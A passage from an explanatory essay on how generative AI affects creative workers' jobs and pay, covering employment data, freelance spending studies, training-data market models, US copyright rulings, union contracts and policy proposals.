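Job counts up to 2026 look much worse. The economics writer Joseph Politano calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that America's creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Similar losses had previously occurred only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

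Politano is cautious about blaming AI for job losses in the arts. Hollywood companies have merged and moved production abroad, and audiences have turned to social media. Newspapers and magazines were losing jobs for decades before ChatGPT. Media companies also say little about how much AI they use, partly to avoid a public backlash and partly to protect their copyrights. His best evidence for AI's role is that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment keeps growing. That contrast may overstate AI's role, though, because live entertainment had further to recover after the pandemic.

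Makridis's and Politano's findings are compatible because the two measured different things. Makridis studied the pay of people who work as artists, including the self-employed. Politano counted jobs in creative industries, including those of accountants and technicians, but his count would miss a designer who lost her job and carried on as a freelancer. An industry can lose many jobs while the artists who remain earn about the same. Live performance may also protect the artists who can do it, though novelists and animators have no obvious equivalent. Politano recalls that when the internet made recorded music cheap, musicians came to rely more on concerts and merchandise, and recordings became partly advertisements for tours.

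## Who keeps the gain: workers, employers, platforms or AI suppliers

Forecasts of commoditisation and of superstar pay both concern how income is divided among workers, but much of the value that AI adds may never reach workers. Suppose a design agency pays a designer a salary to make ten logos a month and sells them for $800 each. With an AI tool, she makes 30. If the agency can sell them all at the same price, its monthly revenue rises from $8,000 to $24,000, but it doesn't have to raise her salary.

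The extra $16,000 could go to several people or companies. Her salary rises if other agencies bid for her, and the agency keeps the money if it could easily replace her. Clients gain if agencies compete until a logo costs about $267, which would bring the agency's revenue back to $8,000. If the agency relies on one website to find clients, or on one company for its AI tool, that company can take some of the money by raising its prices.

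### Small firms and their suppliers

*The Headless Firm* predicts that in fast-changing fields such as law and software, a few people directing many AI agents will do work that used to need a large company, and will earn more than the large company's staff. The paper adds that the small firm can pay more only if platforms and AI model suppliers don't take the surplus.

Suppose a firm of ten people has $10 million in revenue, pays $1 million for AI and has $4 million of other costs. That leaves $500,000 per person for pay and profit. If the AI supplier raised its bill to $5 million, only $100,000 per person would be left. The price and quality of the nearest rival model limit how much the supplier can charge, because the firm could switch.

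One of the paper's examples of a tiny, rich firm is Midjourney, with an estimated $200 million in revenue and fewer than 40 employees. But Midjourney is itself an AI supplier, since it makes its own image generator, so its success is weak evidence about firms that have to rent their models. The other main example, the messaging service WhatsApp, had about 55 employees and over 450 million users when Facebook bought it for $19 billion in 2014, long before generative AI.

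Platforms could also take the gain if one company controls how clients find AI agents, check their reputation and pay for them. Open standards for connecting AI systems to other software make this less likely, unless a single vendor controls the standard. Even if suppliers and platforms charge little, competition among the small firms may pass most of the gain to their clients. The paper is theoretical, and its two authors founded a company that builds this kind of software.

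### Three cents on the dollar

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses companies' spending to study who keeps the gain. Stevens works for Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses, and the data are Ramp's records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The study covers firms that were already buying from freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, and counts payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending.

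Stevens grouped the firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the spring of 2022, then used a difference-in-differences comparison to measure how each group's spending changed after ChatGPT's release, relative to the firms that had relied on freelancers least. The heaviest users cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised the AI share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that they added 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelancers. The estimate for the next-heaviest group was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

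If the 3-cent figure is right, then for every dollar freelancers lose, the AI supplier gets 3 cents and the client keeps 97. The figure is rough, though, because the two changes in share imply about 5 cents, and the paper's claim of a 20- to 25-fold saving implies 4 or 5.

A bigger problem with using shares is that they can fall even when freelancers lose no income. If a young firm spent $8,000 of its $10,000 budget on freelancers in 2022 and now spends $8,000 of $100,000, its freelance share has fallen from 80 per cent to 8 per cent. Firms that relied very heavily on freelancers in one quarter were also likely to rely on them less later, with or without AI. The heaviest users' share was already falling between late 2021 and early 2022, although Stevens points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

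The comparison also leaves out any AI spending common to all the groups. Across the whole sample, AI rose from nothing to 2.85 per cent of spending, while freelance platforms fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent. The two AI suppliers' share of spending therefore rose by more than five times as much as the platforms' share fell. Most of that AI spending probably had nothing to do with replacing freelancers, but it means that 3 cents is a poor guide to how much AI suppliers earn.

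The study can't show what happened to total demand for labour, as Stevens says. Suppose a firm drops $100,000 of freelance work, spends $3,000 on AI and hires an engineer for $90,000 to run it. The study would record a saving of 97 per cent, although the firm's spending on people fell by only 10 per cent. Clients also spend what they save, or pass it on in lower prices, and that money pays for somebody's work, though it may not be the freelancer's. More than half of the firms that used freelance platforms in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Some would have stopped anyway, but that pattern fits the fall in spending that Upwork reports.

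### Why employers may automate the best-paid tasks

Salaried workers could lose pay if their jobs are standardised. In the model by Fukui and colleagues, pay at large firms falls because standardised jobs are easy to refill. Managers may also choose technology to make workers easier to replace.

Suppose a product brings in $10 million a year and the people who make it get $5 million, which is $2 million more than they could earn elsewhere. A new system makes them replaceable, so their pay drops to $3 million. The system does slightly worse work and revenue falls to $9 million, but the owners now get $6 million instead of $5 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and that those workers' earnings suffer. In companies with hostile labour relations, managers may also want automation because it weakens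 the union.

This matters for the superstar forecast, because managers have most reason to cut the premium they pay to star employees. That premium is safest where the star can leave and take her clients or her reputation with her.

AI can also reduce what employers pay to motivate workers. Some firms share profits because they can't watch everyone, and AI makes monitoring cheap. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a call-centre company in Colombia, has used AI to analyse video from cameras in employees' homes and send managers screenshots of people eating at their desks or looking at their phones.

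### What creators can withhold

AI suppliers need the work of illustrators and novelists to train their models. If illustrators and novelists could refuse to supply it, they could ask for a share of the suppliers' income. Copyright gives them part of that power. It protects what a writer has written or an artist has drawn, but not their style (Liang and Lu, 2026, *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*). Critics of this limit say that buyers often pay for style, so AI can take an artist's customers without breaking the law. Defenders reply that letting people own styles would give a few of them control over large areas of art and make it harder for others to build on their work.

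Liang and Lu propose a different test, under which an AI-made work infringes an existing one if the system could not have produced it without that work in its training data. They prove that if very unusual works are rare enough, almost no AI output infringes once the training data is large, because the system could have produced the same result from other works. If truly unusual works keep appearing, some AI output will always depend on a single creator. So even this rule, which is more generous to creators, would give a typical illustrator little bargaining power, though a highly original one might have much more.

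### The originality penalty

Original creators may still do badly in such a market. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models one AI company that buys training material from many creators. If the law lets the company take everything for free, creators in the model put in no effort, because they have no other income. Real novelists also earn money from readers, so the more relevant case is strong copyright, where the company has to pay.

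Suppose each hour an original creator works is worth $100 to the company, and working $h$ hours takes effort she values at $5h^2$ dollars, so each hour is harder than the last. The ideal is ten hours, because any further work would take effort she values at more than $100 an hour. To get $h$ hours from her, the company has to pay $10h$ dollars for every hour. Ten hours would cost $1,000 and leave the company no profit. It makes the most profit, $250, by offering $50 an hour, and she then works five hours, half the ideal.

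When a creator's work is much like everyone else's, the ideal number of hours is small, because the first account of a news event is valuable but the tenth adds very little. If the company cut those hours much further, it would lose more in quality than it saved in pay. In a large market of such creators, each works about 79 per cent of the ideal hours.

Both results come from the same cause. To get one more hour the company must pay more for all the others, so it behaves as if effort cost twice what it really does. When the value of an extra hour is constant, doubling the cost halves the hours. When that value falls in proportion to $1/h^2$, the ideal number of hours is the one at which $1/h^2$ matches a cost proportional to $h$. This fixes $h^3$, and doubling the cost halves it:

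$$\frac{h_{\text{market}}}{h_{\text{ideal}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{2}} \approx 0.79$$

Dai and colleagues use the term "originality penalty" to mean that the market falls further short of what original creators' work is worth than it does for other creators. Original creators don't necessarily earn less per hour than others, but those who can earn more elsewhere may leave. In a second version of the model, the company pays everyone the same price. As its AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the price drops, possibly so far that original creators give up.

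The model's weakest assumption is that only one company buys her work. If several AI companies wanted it, they would bid the price up towards $100 an hour. The model also assumes that the company can measure effort. Dai and colleagues don't test the model on data.

They propose an organisation that bargains for all creators at once, as ASCAP does for songwriters. In the example, it would set the price at $100 an hour, so she would work ten hours and gain $500 after accounting for her effort, while the company would gain nothing. A fixed rebate of $250 to the company would then leave each with $250, which is twice what she had before and leaves the company no worse off. The organisation would need to know whose work is original, which is hard, and would probably need an exemption from competition law. It might also have to make membership compulsory.

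### American copyright rulings up to late 2026

American courts have so far given creators only a partial right to charge for training. Dai and colleagues summarise two 2025 rulings by federal judges in California. One judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought but not on copies from pirate websites. The other ruled in Meta's favour on very similar facts, but said the authors suing it might have won with better evidence.

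Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. By the time a judge gave final approval in July 2026, authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The payment is significant for a typical author, but it compensates for piracy and doesn't set a price for training. Under the Anthropic ruling, a company that buys one copy of a new novel can train on it without paying the author anything more.

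Creators did better in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). On 29 September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for the start-up ROSS to train a search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing legal research service. It was the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, an argument illustrators could also make against image generators. But it noted that the tool was not generative AI and only returned passages from judges' opinions.

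Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

### Unions, platform rules and labels

Writers and performers can bargain over AI without waiting for the courts. Liang and Lu note that studios' use of digital likenesses was a central issue in the 2023 strike by the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and in its later contract talks over AI. A union can also set a minimum fee for a script, so a studio can't pay less when AI wrote the first draft.

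Employers evidently expect AI protections in union contracts to cost them something. *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, by the sociologists Petre and Ticona, reports that media companies negotiating with the Writers Guild of America East have resisted these protections as stubbornly as they resist paying for health care, even when they had no clear plans for using AI. It is harder to tell whether the protections have raised pay, because American film and television were losing jobs for several reasons over the same few years. Union agreements also do little for freelance illustrators or self-published novelists, who have no common employer to negotiate with. If the protections make staff more expensive, they also give managers another reason to automate.

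Platforms can change how income is shared by deciding which work customers see, as Deezer does by not recommending AI songs. Limits on uploads seem to do less, since the number of new e-books on Amazon kept rising even with a limit in place. But platforms' interests differ from those of creators. The stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied keeps most of the price of each picture, so it gained when AI images raised total sales at human artists' expense.

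Sales of human-made images fell there even though the site labelled AI ones, which suggests that labelling AI work isn't enough to protect human artists. A label saying that a person made the work might do more if buyers would pay extra for it, as some readers and collectors surely would. It would have to be hard to fake, or sellers of AI work would use it too. It would also need a definition of "human-made". Some of the novels that Chakrabarty and Liu studied are mostly human-written with a little AI text, and it isn't clear whether they would qualify.

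### Policies that would change who gains

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to encourage AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, and they discuss nine kinds of policy. They raise some of the objections below themselves, such as the objection to prizes.

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to buy AI that assists staff | Schools and hospitals could use the same tools to employ fewer people |
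| Hire more AI experts in government | AI companies can pay them far more |
| Fund research on how people and AI can work together | Companies now hire most new AI researchers and lead the field |
| Offer prizes for the best tools | Many publicly funded firms would fail, which voters may not accept |
| Tax hiring and software equally | Software that helps workers would cost more too |
| Enforce competition law against dominant AI firms | Cheaper AI could also speed up automation |
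| Give workers a say in how employers use AI | Employers may automate faster to avoid it |
| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use in training | Employers could make staff sign the right away |
| Loosen licensing rules for skilled jobs | Licensed professionals would lose income |

The first proposal has the best precedent. In 2009 the United States began to offer hospitals money for adopting electronic health records, and to penalise those that didn't. The share of hospitals with them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. Public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health care, so the government could promote AI tools in the same way. But the precedent covers only what hospitals bought, not whether their staff were better off.

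Buying the right tool may not be enough either. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, although the assistant is meant to give workers more independence and the app to control them. An employer could turn the assistant into something like Amazon's app.

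The proposal on expertise would apply to employees as well as artists. When a company trains AI on its best employees' work, those employees are in effect training their own replacement, usually for no extra pay. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, an AI assistant seems to have spread the habits of the best customer-support agents, who gained little from it themselves. A right to payment would reward such workers but make it more expensive to help beginners.

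Looser licensing would make expertise less scarce. If nurse practitioners could legally take on more of doctors' work, patients would probably pay less, at doctors' expense. Research on licensing mostly finds that it raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. Protecting workers' expertise keeps it scarce, so a government that also loosened licences would have to decide which experts to protect.
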